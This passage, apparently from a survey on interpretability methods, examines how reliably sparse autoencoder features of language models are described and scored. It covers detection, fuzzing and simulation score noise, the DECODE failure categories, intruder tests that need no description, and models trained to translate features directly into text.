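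An ICC of 0.18 makes it risky to pick features by score. The average detection score in that experiment was about 0.62, so a feature that scored 0.75 would be expected to score only about 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.64 on another draw. Choosing the highest-scoring features to show in a paper therefore partly selects for luck. On both models, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would, which with about 240 features means fewer than one shared feature on average.

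The simulation results warrant more caution because the average score over all the features on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent random variation in the samples chosen for each feature should almost cancel out over 239 features, so something must have changed for all of them at once, perhaps the texts used for scoring. One feature received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65.

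Van der Ben and colleagues also call fuzzing unreliable under every change they made. However, their average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, there is little real difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues also found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other test, with a correlation of 0.69. The low reliability may therefore be specific to the version of the test that van der Ben and colleagues used. Their experiments also used only one scorer and one layer per model.

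### Is the feature at fault, or the description?

DECODE helps a person find out what went wrong when a description gets a low score. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, it shows 20 samples from across the activation range, descriptions by three language models, and three scores for each description. Three researchers each labelled some of the features in a session of about two hours, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest.

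| Category | Meaning | Features, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the samples | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The samples share no pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared spelling or word form | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 243–731 |

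Noisy activation and incoherent splitting come from the SAE, so a better explainer can't fix them, while missed syntax and missed context come from the description. All three researchers attributed most failures to the SAE.

Anyone who reads one feature at a time will miss splitting. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active on "state". Each had coherent samples and an accurate description. A researcher had to compare the two to see that the first covered the "sta" words except "state".

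The totals are rough, because the classifier was often wrong. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against labels that one of them had made with help from a language model. The researchers' own labels had an average $F_1$ of 0.60 to 0.65 over the five categories, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. Still, the human judgements added information that scores alone had missed, because a rule based only on scores and similarity between features put 58% of the noisy features in the "well explained" category.

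The test can also be at fault, but DECODE has no category for this. The description of the web-address feature did well on one test and badly on another. When results differ like this, a researcher should check what the second test required before blaming the feature or the explainer.

### Interpretability without a description

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose propose evaluating features without describing them. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell samples that activate it from samples that don't.

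The main test shows a reader five snippets. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not. Active tokens are marked, as are random tokens in the intruder, so that the marks don't give it away. The reader has to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the samples came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Human intruder scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with detection scores for the same features, so a detection score is a weak guide to whether people can see a pattern.

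The task can also test whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In this version all five snippets activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak snippet among four of the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong one among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Strong snippets therefore resemble each other enough for a weak one to stand out, but weak snippets don't form a clear group. If most features represented one concept that was either present or absent, Llama should have scored close to 20% in both cases.

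For large dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose replace the reader with a small model that turns each sample into a vector. For a new active sample $q$, with $N$ active samples $e_i^+$ and $N$ inactive samples $e_i^-$, they compute

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^-)\right).$$

A positive value means that $q$ is closer to the active samples. Repeating the comparison for inactive samples gives a score for how well the results separate the two kinds. These scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human scores, which rose to 0.78 after further training of the small model on a similar task.

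This definition suits data that words describe poorly. A listener might reliably pick out the one clip that lacks a certain texture without having a name for it, and an engineer might do the same with a vibration trace. Requiring a description would count such features as failures. But the test doesn't identify the concept. A set of recordings by one speaker could pass because of the voice, the microphone or the length of the vowels.

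### Outside text

Paulo and Belrose tested only text, but parts of both approaches should work elsewhere. Collecting activations, sampling across the range and choosing inactive samples require only the activations. The intruder test also needs someone who can perceive the samples, and the vector version needs a model that places similar samples close together. *From Activation to Intervention* provides some support from images, where a language model predicted activations slightly better from the top images than from a written description.

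The explainer and the scorer are the parts likely to fail, because both have to read the sample. A language model may receive 500 sensor readings as text and still fail to detect a change in frequency. Its description will then be vague and its answers close to guesses, so the feature will score about 0.5, as an incoherent feature would. A researcher can separate the two cases by first testing the language model on samples with a known pattern, such as synthetic series with and without a level shift. If it can't tell those apart, its scores can't show whether a real feature is coherent.

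Another option is to give the language model information it can read. Simon and Zou supplied database entries along with the proteins, and a researcher could likewise supply computed properties of a signal. The description can then mention only what the entries or properties record. Matching features to annotations or labelling them with synthetic signals has the same limit.

### From samples to direct translation

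Some researchers now describe features without using samples. Meng and colleagues add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to write the description. Once trained, the system doesn't need to search a dataset. The largest model they tried, Gemma 3 27B, trained on the most data, wrote descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 56% of features sampled from across the dictionary. For the smallest model, agreement was 4% to 7% at the deepest layer tested.

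The system is still limited by top samples, however. Meng and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia descriptions based on top-activating text, and judged the results against descriptions of the same kind. If the samples made a feature for the token "coff" look like a feature for coffee, the system would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. Meng and colleagues also trained and tested the system only on features with clear descriptions, so the results don't apply to the many features without one.

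Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move in December 2026, shifting its focus away from fully explaining neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that do this, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
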